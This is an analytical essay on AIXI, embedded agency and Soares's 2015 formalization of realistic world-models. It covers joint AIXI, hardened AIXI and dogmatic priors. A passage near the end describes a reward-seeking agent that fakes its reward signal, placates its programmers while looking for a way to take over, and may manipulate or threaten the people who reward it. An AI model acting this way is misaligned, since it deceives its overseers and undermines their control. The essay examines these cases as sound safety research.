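In his 2015 report, Soares removed the opponent. The agent now faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten, for a reward of 10. To crack it, the agent must reverse a hash, which means finding the input that a scrambling function turned into a given output. This normally takes an enormous amount of computation. The box contains a thermometer. If the agent gets too hot, the box destroys the prizes and the reward is 0.

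In 2014 this was a game that AIXItl would lose, but in 2015 he used it as an example of a problem that the Legg-Hutter measure cannot express. The environments in that measure receive only a list of actions. Two agents that always take the same actions therefore get the same Legg-Hutter score in every environment, even if one looks them up in a short table and the other finds them by exhaustive search. In the Heating Up game they both choose to take one prize, but the first gets 1 and the second gets 0 if its search makes it hot enough. Whether any agent could earn the 10 depends on its hardware, which the measure also leaves out.

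When the report came out, a reader asked why the robot couldn't have heat sensors, so that its temperature would be part of its observations and it could learn which actions led to heat. Soares replied that the Legg-Hutter measure has no channel to carry heat from the agent to the environment. With such a channel, a high-scoring agent might succeed, but AIXItl almost certainly would not, because it can't consider doing less computation for a few steps.

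Ten years later, Cole Wyeth's *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025) made a similar objection more forcefully. Wyeth, an admirer of AIXI who has worked with Hutter, thought the game was a poor example. He argued that if an approximation of AIXI controls which calculations run on its hardware, it will learn what accompanies them, including heat. If it doesn't control them, the game is rather unfair, and the agent will still learn to predict that it is going to overheat.

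Wyeth's objection is convincing against the 2014 game. AIXItl does about the same amount of work in every cycle, so none of its actions could cool it down, and the game penalizes it for something it cannot change. The objection is weaker against the point Soares made in 2015, because even if an agent learns to manage its heat well, doing so does not raise its score on the Legg-Hutter measure.

### What AIXI can learn about its own body

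Wyeth's objection relies on a more general claim, that Solomonoff induction can learn about the agent's own body the same way it learns about anything else. One reader had defended this claim at length in the discussion of Soares's 2014 games. He argued that if people can learn a fact about the world that Solomonoff induction can't, then human learning must be uncomputable, which he found hard to believe. He also doubted that MIRI's researchers could have overlooked something so simple, and kept asking what he had missed.

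Eventually he tried to describe the hypothesis that AIXI would need. He imagined AIXI as a chip in a robot, in a room with a mirror. One possible program simulates the whole room, including the camera, the motors and the chip's waste heat. AIXI could come to favour this program because it predicts the camera images so well.

This is a good answer to much of what Bensinger said about anvils. Such a program needs no special rule to produce blank images after a crash. The simulated anvil crushes the simulated camera, and the program prints whatever signal a broken camera gives. If the anvil destroys the motors too, AIXI's later actions have no effect. Oddly, AIXI still calculates what it would choose after the crash, but it can predict that the choice will make no difference.

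Then the reader reached the chip. The simulation can follow light into the camera, the resulting signal along the wires to the chip's input pins, and another signal from the output pins to the motors. But it can't calculate the output from the input, because AIXI supplies each action to the program from outside. "Found the Cartesian boundary!" he wrote, and thanked Soares for his patience. He later wondered whether he had read Hutter correctly, but the equation supports his discovery, since it contains no sum over the ways in which the environment might produce an action.

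The gap is narrower than Bensinger's three signs suggest. Another reader pointed out that some programs on AIXI's list ignore its actions after a certain time and let a "successor" control the robot. AIXI's hypotheses can therefore include its own replacement. The successor has to be computable, so it can't be another AIXI. The hypothesis also has to gain enough weight before the replacement happens, when there may be little evidence for it. The two people debating this concluded that they didn't really disagree.

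Damage to the calculation itself is a harder case. Soares said AIXItl might notice that the contents of its memory match its own reasoning. But it would not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from altering those contents, because it takes its future reasoning for granted.

Wyeth, who defends AIXI, arrived at almost the same example when he looked for a better version of Heating Up, which he had rejected as unfair. In his version, the heat makes the hardware take actions that the agent did not intend. He credits a simpler version to Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up the site of a nuclear accident and some rooms have enough radiation to flip bits in its memory. The robot misbehaves each time it enters one of these rooms. AIXI plans its own actions and never predicts them, so it keeps going back, each time planning to behave properly. This example is stronger for the critics than Heating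 Up because the robot could stay out of the rooms, so Wyeth's complaint about unfairness doesn't apply.

### How serious is the fault?

Bensinger wrote that Solomonoff induction "isn't a viable conceptual foundation for artificial intelligence" because of its Cartesian boundary rather than its uncomputability, so more data or computing power would not help. He expected agents that relied on its hypotheses to be weak and unpredictable.

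Soares called AIXI a useful model with something missing. He agreed that a physical AIXItl would be extraordinarily powerful, and said his games were not a condemnation of it, since Hutter had not designed it for studying self-modification. He concluded that building better and better approximations of AIXI would not be enough to produce an ideal agent. He called this a fairly weak and obvious claim, and several people who had argued with him accepted it.

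Soares was not entirely consistent. In the discussion of the games, he said that he was making no claim about what Solomonoff induction could learn. But when he introduced Botworld, he had written that an agent like AIXI could not understand how heat might cause errors in its memory. A reader then quoted that sentence to him, and he stood by it.

Soares and Bensinger also disagree less than their verdicts suggest. Soares said he saw the difficulty as a "priors problem", meaning that Bayesian updating is fine but Solomonoff may have chosen the wrong hypotheses and starting weights. Bensinger's proposal also keeps Bayesian updating, but changes the hypotheses to simple physical worlds combined with simple bridge rules. Bensinger regarded this change as abandoning Solomonoff's foundation, though Soares could describe it as choosing a better prior.

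The milder verdict has more support. The games and the radiation example show that AIXI is not ideal for every embedded agent, but they don't show that a theory based on Solomonoff induction is beyond repair. For that, Bensinger would have needed an alternative that handled the same cases better. Near the end of the dialogue, Xia says that Bensinger's proposal might be even more flawed than AIXI, but too vague for anyone to see the flaws yet. Bensinger calls this a completely reasonable worry.

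## Can the critics' complaint be proved within AIXI's own theory?

Since AIXI has an exact definition, it should be possible to prove a complaint about it, but the critics mostly argued from examples. When Wyeth announced the 2025 paper he wrote with Hutter, he said he had looked for a solid proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent and found none, so the two of them investigated the question.

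Part of the complaint can be shown without a theorem: AIXI's equation contains no probabilities for actions, so AIXI has no beliefs about what it will do. But nobody had settled whether the obvious repair works. Wyeth and Hutter write that other researchers usually assumed it would fail, and cite as an example a 2015 paper by Fallenstein, Soares and their MIRI colleague Jessica Taylor.

### Predicting the joint history

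The repair is to apply Solomonoff induction to the joint history, the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Each hypothesis is then a program that outputs both the agent's actions and its percepts, instead of taking the actions as input. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Wyeth recalls that when he first worked with Hutter, he thought he had solved the problem this way.

To evaluate an action $a_t$ after a history *h*, joint AIXI asks which percepts tend to follow when the history continues with that action:

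$$\xi(e_t \mid h\,a_t) = \frac{\xi(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi(h\,a_t)}$$

Here $\xi(x)$ is the probability, under the weighted mixture of all hypotheses, that the history begins with *x*. Joint AIXI plans with these probabilities as AIXI does with its own, by alternating sums and maxima.

An action now affects the weights of the hypotheses before any percept comes back. In the earlier example, environments A and B had weights 0.8 and 0.2, action L earned 0.5 in A, and action R earned 1 in B. AIXI took L, because its expected reward was 0.4, compared with 0.2 for R. Suppose the hypotheses also predict the agent's actions, and R has a probability of 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B. Taking R would reduce the weights to 0.08 for A and 0.18 for B. B would then have 69% of the total weight, so R has an expected reward of 0.69. Taking L would leave A with 97% of the total, so L has an expected reward of 0.49. Joint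 AIXI therefore takes R, even though it has the same observations as AIXI.

Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory, and whether it is an improvement is disputed. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give the example of a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An evidential agent refuses to stroke a kitten because stroking it would be evidence of infection, even though stroking can't cause infection. But when two copies of one program must decide separately whether to cooperate, each copy's choice is excellent evidence about the other's, and AIXI has no way to use it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, count the ability to use such evidence as a main advantage of agents that predict themselves. They also prove that this advantage depends entirely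 on correlation between the agent's beliefs about itself and its beliefs about the environment. If the two are independent, the agent chooses exactly as an ordinary dualist agent would.

### Why the usual guarantee no longer applies

Solomonoff induction's guarantee holds only if the true source of the data is among the hypotheses. AIXI's percepts come from the environment, which Hutter assumes to be computable, whereas joint AIXI's data comes partly from joint AIXI itself.

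Uncomputability causes trouble here. The hypotheses are distributions that a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only rise towards the right value. The mixture $\xi$ also has this property, but the fraction above divides one such quantity by another, and the result may not have it. Choosing the best action is probably harder still. So even in a very simple environment, the joint history may not match any hypothesis on the list. Meulemans and colleagues, who include Hutter, consider this enough reason to reject joint AIXI as a theory of embedded agents, but they note that Wyeth and Hutter never proposed it as one.

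But a failed assumption doesn't prove that the agent fails. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions, so predicting them badly may not matter much. It needs to predict percepts well, and percepts may still follow a simple rule once the actions are known.

### A pattern that any child would learn

For six years, it was an open question whether Solomonoff induction can find a simple rule in an otherwise unpredictable sequence. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane answered it in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), using a sequence in which every even bit copies the bit before it and the odd bits can be anything. They write that any child would quickly learn to predict the even bits, but they proved that for some choices of the odd bits, Solomonoff induction never becomes confident about the even ones.

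This is because some programs halt or get stuck in a loop. The probabilities of 0 and 1 as the next bit therefore add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the sequence stops. Lattimore and colleagues found sequences for which this remainder stays large.

Their construction starts with a tiny threshold, such as $2^{-100}$. A procedure calculates better and better approximations of the mixture, and whenever one possible next bit has more weight than the threshold, it prints the other bit. Each printed bit discards at least $2^{-100}$ of the total weight, so the procedure eventually stops printing, though it keeps searching forever. Neither continuation of the string then has more weight than the threshold, but the string itself has far more, because the program that printed it is short and needs little beyond the number 100. If the threshold is small enough, Solomonoff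 induction assigns a probability close to 1 to the string ending there. Lattimore and colleagues joined infinitely many such strings together, with ever smaller thresholds, and then doubled every bit.

Wyeth and Hutter turned this into a result about agents by treating the odd bits as actions and the even bits as percepts. Their environment has two actions, 0 and 1, and returns a reward equal to the action. For some infinite sequence of actions, the product of the probabilities that joint AIXI gives to the rewards it receives falls to zero.

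This can't happen with AIXI's usual mixture, because the copying environment has a fixed prior weight there and the product can never fall below it. (Solomonoff's limit on total error depends on the same kind of floor.) The joint mixture therefore does not dominate AIXI's, meaning that there is no constant *c* above zero such that the joint mixture always gives the percepts at least *c* times the probability that AIXI's mixture gives them. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate the joint mixture either, since treating actions as evidence should sometimes improve predictions.

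This confirms the critics' suspicion that AIXI's learning guarantee would not hold after the obvious repair. The failure is milder than it sounds, though. Lattimore and colleagues point out that the correct bit always keeps at least some fixed share of the probability, while the wrong bit's share becomes negligible in comparison. Joint AIXI therefore doesn't come to expect the wrong reward, but it repeatedly gives weight to the possibility that there won't be another one.

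Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this missing probability is naturally read as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. On that reading, joint AIXI has the opposite fault to the one Bensinger called immortalism. Ordinary AIXI's mixture also has missing probability, which counts against Bensinger's claim that AIXI can't consider receiving no more percepts. This doesn't affect his other argument, that programs which stop when the anvil lands would have too little weight.

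### Would joint AIXI ever do this to itself?

The theorem proves only that a damaging sequence of actions exists. Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them, because they could find no useful guarantee about what joint AIXI would choose. They leave open whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

In the paper's own example, action 1 always earns 1 and action 0 always earns nothing. An agent that always took action 1 would see an endless run of ones, which Solomonoff induction learns easily. The damaging sequence can't be computable, so joint AIXI would have to behave strangely to produce it, returning to action 0 forever in a pattern that no program could reproduce. It might do this if it came to treat action 1 as a sign that its history was about to end. The paper doesn't rule that out, but the possibility falls well short of showing that joint AIXI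 fails in practice.

Normalising the mixture, a small change, gives a positive result. It means dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of those probabilities. If the correct bit has a probability of 0.3 and the wrong bit 0.001, normalising raises the correct bit's probability to 0.3/0.301, or about 0.997. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised predictor eventually learns any computable pattern of this kind, however irregular the rest of the sequence is. Roughly, a program that follows the pattern up to some point and then breaks it has to specify that point. Along any infinite sequence, the total weight of programs that break the pattern becomes negligible compared with the weight of those that continue it correctly.

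For agents, Wyeth and Hutter conclude that normalised joint AIXI learns to predict every deterministic environment in which the percepts never stop, whatever actions it takes. They don't know whether this holds for environments with a random element, and they doubt that it does. The learning can also take arbitrarily long, whereas AIXI converges quickly in both cases. And if the missing probability is the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, normalising makes the agent certain that it will never die.

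Wyeth and Hutter briefly mention another mixture that may be more promising. It turns each hypothesis about the joint history into a rule for predicting percepts given actions, then combines these rules, so a hypothesis no longer loses weight for predicting the agent's actions badly. This mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and the joint one, so AIXI's floor applies again. They call it fascinating but don't develop an agent from it.

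Overall, they partly defend Hutter, arguing that he was right to give actions their own channel in 2000 because it is so difficult to prove anything about joint AIXI. The Cartesian boundary that the critics objected to also makes AIXI's guarantees provable.

Work on the theory has continued in 2026. AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that launched in July, plans to use AIXI to model the risks of superintelligent AI. But no title in Wyeth's list of posts up to mid-August mentions an answer to the open questions about joint AIXI.

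### Planning one step at a time

Joint AIXI predicts its past behaviour but plans as if it controlled its future behaviour. It assumes that it will take the best available action in every later cycle.

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways for an evidential agent to plan. It can treat each action as evidence only when the plan reaches that action, or it can treat its entire future policy as evidence from the start. Joint AIXI does the first. Wyeth and Hutter admit that this is a little short-sighted, because an agent's later intentions might also be evidence about its next percept.

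Wyeth now prefers an agent that chooses only its present action and predicts all the later ones:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \cdots \mid h\,a\right]$$

The factors γ discount later rewards. The bracket contains no further maxima because the average covers the agent's later actions as well as its later percepts. Averaging over later actions is closer to how an embedded agent should see itself, as something whose future behaviour depends on the world.

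A puzzle that Wyeth calls "sink or swim" shows how such an agent can lack confidence in itself. An agent wants to get to another island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose that arriving is worth 10, staying put 0 and drowning −100. An agent that plans the whole sequence jumps in, because it assumes that it will then choose to swim. An agent that plans one step ahead, and gives itself a 10% chance of choosing to sink, expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 from jumping in, so it stays put and never finds out that it would have swum.

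Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off in planning the whole sequence, which removes the hesitation but also prevents the agent from considering that something might interfere with its later actions. He tried to prove that an agent does nearly as well as possible if it is almost sure it will keep choosing in the same way. He later marked the theorem as broken because the proof mishandled the value of actions the agent would not take.

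Planning one step ahead also makes uncomputability matter more. Joint AIXI could perhaps manage with good predictions of percepts alone, but this agent also needs good predictions of its own actions, which ordinary hypotheses can't provide. Wyeth's version therefore gives the hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, which makes them as computationally powerful as the agent.

### Action corruption

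Predicting one's own actions matters most when something can change them. Wyeth calls such changes action corruption. Formally, a function takes the agent's chosen action and the history so far, and returns the action the robot carries out. For the robot at the nuclear site, the function returns the chosen action in clean rooms and sometimes a different one in rooms where radiation flips bits.

Suppose AIXI chooses to go left in a contaminated room, but the robot goes right. What AIXI learns depends on which action enters its history. If the history contains "right", the camera images match the recorded action, so AIXI has no evidence that the room scrambles commands and keeps going back. If the history contains "left", the images contradict every program in which the robot obeys its commands, and programs in which some rooms scramble commands gain weight.

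AIXI's definition doesn't specify which of the two actions to record, because in theory they never differ. Hutter had always maintained in conversations with Wyeth that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head, and they eventually traced their disagreement to this ambiguity.

They then designed an agent that Wyeth now calls "hardened AIXI", after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. It ignores the stored record of its actions. Instead, in every cycle, it works out what AIXI would have done first, then what AIXI would have done after that action and the first percept, and so on up to the present. This requires only the list of percepts and a fixed rule for breaking ties.

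Wyeth proved that hardened AIXI with corrupted actions earns the same reward as ordinary AIXI in an environment with the same corruption built in. If the corruption is computable, that environment is already among those AIXI considers. This supports the anonymous specialist's answer to Bensinger about the reversed arm.

The result also suggests an answer to the anvil problem. Engineers could tamper with the robot's computer in small, reversible ways while AIXI watched the effects. The physical laws that best explained those effects would also imply that a falling anvil would permanently scramble the robot's actions. AIXI would then avoid the anvil without representing its choices as the product of a computer. The engineers would need to be careful, but they wouldn't have to write a penalty for every danger by hand.

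Hardened AIXI considerably weakens the claim that a dualist agent can't learn about damage to itself. It is still dualist, with the Cartesian boundary drawn more tightly around the computation, because the corruption affects only the calculation's output. Real radiation could also flip bits while the robot was working out its past choices.

The one-step agent needs no such addition, since it already treats its later actions as things that can go wrong. But it handles some cases differently. If the hardware always swaps two actions, hardened AIXI learns to choose one to get the other. The one-step agent chooses the action it wants carried out, and the hardware carries out the other one. Wyeth thinks the one-step agent's choice is reasonable, because a decision theory should identify the best action for an agent that has control.

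### Computing power

All these agents have unlimited computing power, so the results don't address the critics' complaint that a real agent is smaller than its world. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still called AIXI's uncomputability "the big crux".

Wyeth once hoped AIXI's theory could help here too. He tried to design an AIXI-like supervisor that would send a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoning program, but found the supervisor was too powerful for the arrangement to be interesting. An agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a calculator or scratch paper, so a theory of such agents can't explain when a limited agent should use them. Wyeth credits Demski with persuading him of this. He now believes AIXI can't directly address the problem, although studying its approximations might.

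He also thinks the critics are asking for a lot. A full theory of limited agents would amount to the best possible program for any given machine, and even an approximate one would more or less solve AI. He asks instead how an embedded agent should act if computing power were no constraint, and he concedes that this question may have no answer. Any agent inside a limited universe is limited too, so the theory might not apply to any agent. Researchers could instead consider agents with more and more computing power, but the result might depend on whether the agent's power grows faster than its environment's.

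## How did Soares and Fallenstein turn Hutter's problem into a template for their own?

Before anyone can work out how an embedded agent should act, someone has to state exactly what problem it faces. Soares attempted this in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, which MIRI announced in *New report* in January 2015 as the fifth of six reports on its research agenda. He didn't arrive at a full statement, but he did settle what form it should take, and he got that form from Solomonoff and Hutter. As he read them, both had answered the same three questions:

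1. Which environments are possible?
2. How does an agent score in any one of them?
3. How much does each environment count towards the total score?

### The two scores

In Solomonoff's problem, an environment is any program that prints a stream of bits. Soares writes $M_t$ for the bit that program *M* prints at turn *t*, and $A_t$ for the probability that agent *A* had given to that bit being 1. The agent's score on *M* is

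$$S_M(A) = \sum_t \left[ M_t \log A_t + (1 - M_t)\log(1 - A_t) \right]$$

Since $M_t$ is either 1 or 0, only one of the two terms counts at each turn, and the agent scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct bit. If that probability was 0.9, the agent loses 0.11 points. At 0.5 it loses 0.69, and at 0.1 it loses 2.30. A perfect score is zero. The total score is a weighted sum over all programs, where $\langle M \rangle$ is the length of *M* in bits:

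$$SI(A) = \sum_M 2^{-\langle M \rangle} \, S_M(A)$$

If only one program counted, the best agent would have that program's output built in and would have nothing to learn. The sum has a technical flaw, since an agent that always answers 0.5 scores minus infinity on any program that never stops. Soares admits that the score may not converge but still considers it useful for comparing agents.

In Hutter's problem, the environments are programs of the kind AIXI considers, with each reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Only those whose rewards never add up to more than 1, whatever the agent does, count. The score on one environment is the total reward, and the weighted sum is the Legg-Hutter measure:

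$$R_M(A) = \sum_t r_t \qquad\qquad LH(A) = \sum_M 2^{-\langle M \rangle} \, R_M(A)$$

Suppose environments A and B from the earlier example were the only ones and each lasted a single cycle. An agent that took L would score 1/8 × 0.5 = 0.0625, and one that took R would score 1/32 × 1 = 0.03125.

Soares's version simplifies the one in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which also allowed environments with a random element, as long as a computer could calculate the probabilities. Legg and Hutter based their formula on an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They left out uncomputable environments because most of those have no finite description and too little structure to learn from. They gave simple environments more weight because people treat a preference for simple explanations as a sign of intelligence. For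 example, people taking an intelligence test are expected to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those numbers and continues with 58. Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others.

Soares points out that Solomonoff posed his problem by describing the ideal predictor, and Hutter posed his by describing AIXI. Neither began with a score, and Legg and Hutter's measure came seven years after AIXI. Soares reversed the order by putting the problem before the solution, which let him keep Hutter's questions while rejecting Hutter's agent.

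### "Barring a few minor quibbles"

Soares grants that, apart from a few quibbles, AIXI "fully characterizes a solution to Hutter's interaction problem". He writes that if real agents faced that problem, general intelligence would be a matter of approximating AIXI.

The only quibble he describes concerns the horizon, *h*, which is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. A button gives −1 when the agent presses it, +10 after *h* steps and −100 one step after that. Suppose *h* is 10. At step 1, the agent sees that pressing gives −1 immediately and +10 at step 11. The −100 comes at step 12, beyond its horizon, so pressing seems to be worth 9. At step 2 the agent can see that loss coming but can no longer prevent it. A second press also seems to be worth 9, because its own penalty comes at step 13. The agent therefore presses at every step, even though it knows exactly how the button works.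 From step 12 onwards it gets −1 + 10 − 100 = −91 each time, when it would have got 0 by leaving the button alone.

The trouble comes from a horizon that moves along with the agent. In the one-line equation for AIXI, the horizon is a fixed final cycle *m*. An agent with a fixed horizon presses the button once, ten steps before the end, so that the 10 arrives in the last cycle and the 100 never does. Geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward *n* steps away by $\gamma^n$ for some γ between 0 and 1, also solves the problem. A press is then worth

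$$-1 + 10\gamma^h - 100\gamma^{h+1}$$

The agent never presses, whatever the value of γ. If γ is more than 0.1, the last term outweighs the middle one. If γ is 0.1 or less, the middle term is at most 1 and can't make up for what the agent loses by pressing.

Hutter knew about this problem long before Soares raised it. In 2000, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, he called the choice of horizon the "only significant arbitrariness" in his model. In 2006, in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, he warned that a moving horizon can lead to inconsistent strategies. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out exactly which ways of discounting avoid this. A fixed lifetime does, and so does geometric discounting, the only consistent method that depends just on how far away a reward is. In their example of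 an inconsistent strategy, an agent that looks two steps ahead can take a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. It always prefers to wait one more step, so it never gets anything. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.9, it would wait two steps and take the 3/4.

Soares was right that the button is a minor problem, but choosing a horizon is sometimes harder. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter imagines an agent that can take *l* days of holiday after working √*l* days in a row. If it lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. The longer it lives, the longer it should work first, and an agent with an infinite lifetime puts off its holiday forever. Hutter wasn't sure whether the choice of horizon would prove marginal or central. Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward was meant to make a horizon unnecessary, but it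 doesn't completely solve the problem. An environment that gives a single reward, which rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on the longer the agent waits, stays within the limit and has no best policy.

### A quibble about weights

A more serious gap in Hutter's solution concerns the weights, and Hutter helped to find it. Nine months after Soares's report, Leike and Hutter (2015) published *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which examined the effect of changing the universal machine that determines how long each program is. The change does little harm to a predictor, because one machine can imitate another with a program of fixed length, and this limits the number of extra errors. Leike and Hutter showed that the harm to AIXI is not limited in this way.

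Their proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior. It starts with any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and adds an environment that penalizes departing from it. This environment behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs. Suppose this environment has 99% of the weight and the usual mixture has 1%. Both predict the same percepts while the agent follows the policy, so the weights never change. If value runs from 0 to 1, departing is worth at most 0.01. AIXI therefore keeps doing nothing as long as it expects that to be worth more than 0.01, and it never runs the experiment that would correct its belief.

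This prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it meets the formal requirements. The machine behind it needs only about 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, so in that sense the two are close. But an AIXI built on such a machine can score almost as low on the ordinary Legg-Hutter measure as any agent can. There is also a machine for which doing nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. Hutter had proved that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter found that the same is true of every policy, and concluded that AIXI is only a "relative theory" of intelligence.

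Soares had answered the question about weights by telling the reader to fix some universal machine. That is enough for Solomonoff's problem, but in Hutter's problem the choice of machine can reverse the ranking of agents. This flaw does not depend on the Cartesian boundary, so any score of the same form for embedded agents would probably have it too.

### The same questions for an embedded agent

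Soares could not use all programs as the possible environments of an embedded agent, because almost none of them contain the agent. The natural fix is to count only the programs that do, but he had no definition of what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. In Botworld the algorithm is easy to find, because each robot's program sits in numbered registers. In an arbitrary program, it might be written in another programming language, scattered across memory, or encrypted. With a contrived enough encoding, an observer could read almost any changing pattern as a run of almost any algorithm.

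The list of environments also has to include the real one. Legg and Hutter saw no evidence that a Turing machine couldn't simulate the physical universe. Soares agreed that current physics seems computable to any desired precision, but noted that the world once looked Newtonian. An AI that is supposed to go beyond its programmers' science shouldn't be limited to environments consistent with that science.

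Scoring an embedded agent is difficult because it can change what it will observe. Solomonoff's predictor cannot influence the bits it predicts, but an embedded predictor could cover its camera and then predict darkness with near certainty. Soares asks whether an agent should get credit for making its surroundings more predictable, or for building new sensors. If the agent builds a second camera, it is unclear whether the new images belong in the sum, since the formula assumes a single fixed channel.

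An agent that acts also needs a theory of counterfactuals, which Soares and Fallenstein list as a separate problem in the technical agenda. AIXI can evaluate the consequences of any sequence of actions because every environment program takes actions as input. But a deterministic agent inside a deterministic world takes only one action, and the world has no input where someone could insert another. To say what the agent could have done, such as cracking the box in the Heating Up game without overheating, someone has to define a world in which the same program does something it doesn't do.

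Soares's only comment on the weights is that defining simplicity over "possible realities" may not be trivial. One difficulty is that a very short program can run all other programs in turn, a few steps at a time. A rule based on length alone would rank this program near the top, because it is short and contains every computable agent, but an agent could not predict what will happen next from knowing that it lives there. The rule might also have to count the bits needed to find the agent within the world. Soares hoped that a good answer would show how a reasoner's existence should affect its beliefs.

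Hutter's weights don't carry over automatically either. Meulemans and colleagues considered turning each possible universe into an environment by conditioning on the agent's actions, and letting it keep its old weight. They found that the resulting mixture can make different predictions from the original mixture of universes. As with joint AIXI, how well a universe predicts the agent's actions affects its weight, but an environment's weight doesn't depend on predicting them.

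### Why a bounded predictor rules itself out

Soares argues that limiting a predictor's computing power doesn't make it small enough to fit into its own hypotheses. Suppose a version of Solomonoff induction considers 1,000 programs and runs each for up to 1,000 steps per turn. Running them all could take a million steps per turn. Any world that contains the predictor has to carry out those steps too, so it exceeds the limit of 1,000. The predictor therefore gives zero probability to every world that it could be in.

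No evidence can change this, because Bayesian updating can't raise a probability from zero. Raising the limit on each program's steps doesn't help, because the predictor's own running time rises too. If each program gets a million steps, the predictor may need a billion.

Soares names AIXItl as an example of such a predictor, which isn't quite accurate. Hutter's AIXItl searches through policies and has no list of environments with probabilities attached. The proofs it requires are about expected reward under the full mixture, which has no time limit. The argument still applies in a weaker form. AIXItl runs all its policies in every cycle, so no policy could fully simulate a world containing AIXItl within that policy's own time limit. A policy could still use shortcuts to reason about that world.

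A predictor that rules out its own existence may also predict well, because a program that needs fairly little compute might reproduce what the camera shows without simulating the chip behind it. But the predictor loses realizability, and therefore Solomonoff's guarantee.

Soares concluded that an embedded agent must be able to reason about programs it can't run, which is called reasoning under logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a box that contains a complicated Rube Goldberg machine. A ball enters through one chute and may come out of either of two others. A reasoner may know exactly how the machine is built and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, since it assumes that anyone who knows how the machine is built also knows everything that follows from its design. In 2015 there was no satisfactory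 theory of logical uncertainty.

### Goals that observations cannot express

Soares's other main objection to the Legg-Hutter measure is that it counts only rewards, which are part of what the agent observes, while people usually care about what happens in the world. This objection would apply even if the Cartesian boundary were real.

His example is an agent that watches a video stream and gets a reward whenever smiling faces appear on the screen. An agent with a high Legg-Hutter score would probably keep a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera. Better cameras would only make it harder to produce a convincing fake. The programmers could punish the agent for trying to take control of its rewards, but once it understood that the rewards came from them, it would have a reason to keep them satisfied while it looked for a way to take over.

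Soares adds a real example of a search process getting around its designers' assumptions. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported on a genetic algorithm that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm instead produced a circuit that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

Hutter had considered the problem in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. He expected that any sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, and he called this a general sociological problem, not specific to AIXI. If there was nobody to manipulate, AIXI might alter its reward signal directly, but he thought it would probably resist because tampering was unlikely to help it survive, just as most people avoid hard drugs. This reply works only if tampering reduces the agent's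 later reward. An agent that could tamper and also protect itself, as Soares's agent does by securing its photograph, would have no reason to resist.

Legg and Hutter could answer that the agent with the photograph is intelligent because it achieves the goal it was given. Soares doesn't deny its ability, but he objects that a high score is no evidence that an agent will do what its designers wanted.

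### Finding diamond in a world model

If the score should depend on what happens in the world, someone has to be able to tell from a description of the world how well the goal has been met. To keep the goal simple, Soares again uses the diamond example. The agent's score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time.

In Hutter's framework, a program and the history of actions and percepts together completely describe what happened. The program may simulate every atom in the universe, but nothing in it is labeled as carbon. Two programs could produce the same history while representing matter in completely different ways. One might keep a list of particles with their positions, and the other a quantum wave function in which no single number corresponds to an atom. The scorer has to find the diamond in both. Soares and Fallenstein call this the ontology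 identification problem, where an ontology is the set of basic things someone uses to describe the world.

Soares thinks any accurate model of the real world must contain something that roughly corresponds to atoms, much as an atomic model contains something that corresponds to water. But the correspondence may be complicated, and unclear in borderline cases, and he wanted a method that would still work if the physics turned out to be surprising. Peter de Blanc had started work on the problem in 2011.

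Hutter's answers give an embedded agent's designer almost no help with this, and Soares says so.

### The type of formalization they wanted

Soares doesn't write down a score for embedded agents, but in the style of the other two it would look something like this:

$$\text{Score}(A) = \sum_{W \text{ contains } A} w(W) \cdot U(W)$$

Here *W* is a possible reality, $w(W)$ is its weight, and $U(W)$ is the extent to which *W* meets the designers' goals. Nobody could calculate any part of this formula, since "contains", $w$ and $U$ are all undefined. It resembles the one Yudkowsky used as a warning, in which one undefined term contained the whole difficulty, but Soares offers his three questions as a statement of what is missing, not as a solution.

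The technical agenda explicitly draws on Hutter's work. Soares and Fallenstein argue that to trust an advanced AI, we must understand what problem it is supposed to solve and why we should expect a particular design to solve it. Only the first can be understood before the design exists. They then ask how to measure how well an agent would do in the real world, and a footnote gives the Legg-Hutter measure as a preliminary answer. "This is the type of formalization we are looking for," they write, although they add that it makes many simplifying assumptions. The measure plays a similar role in their argument to Shannon's game tree in their account of chess.

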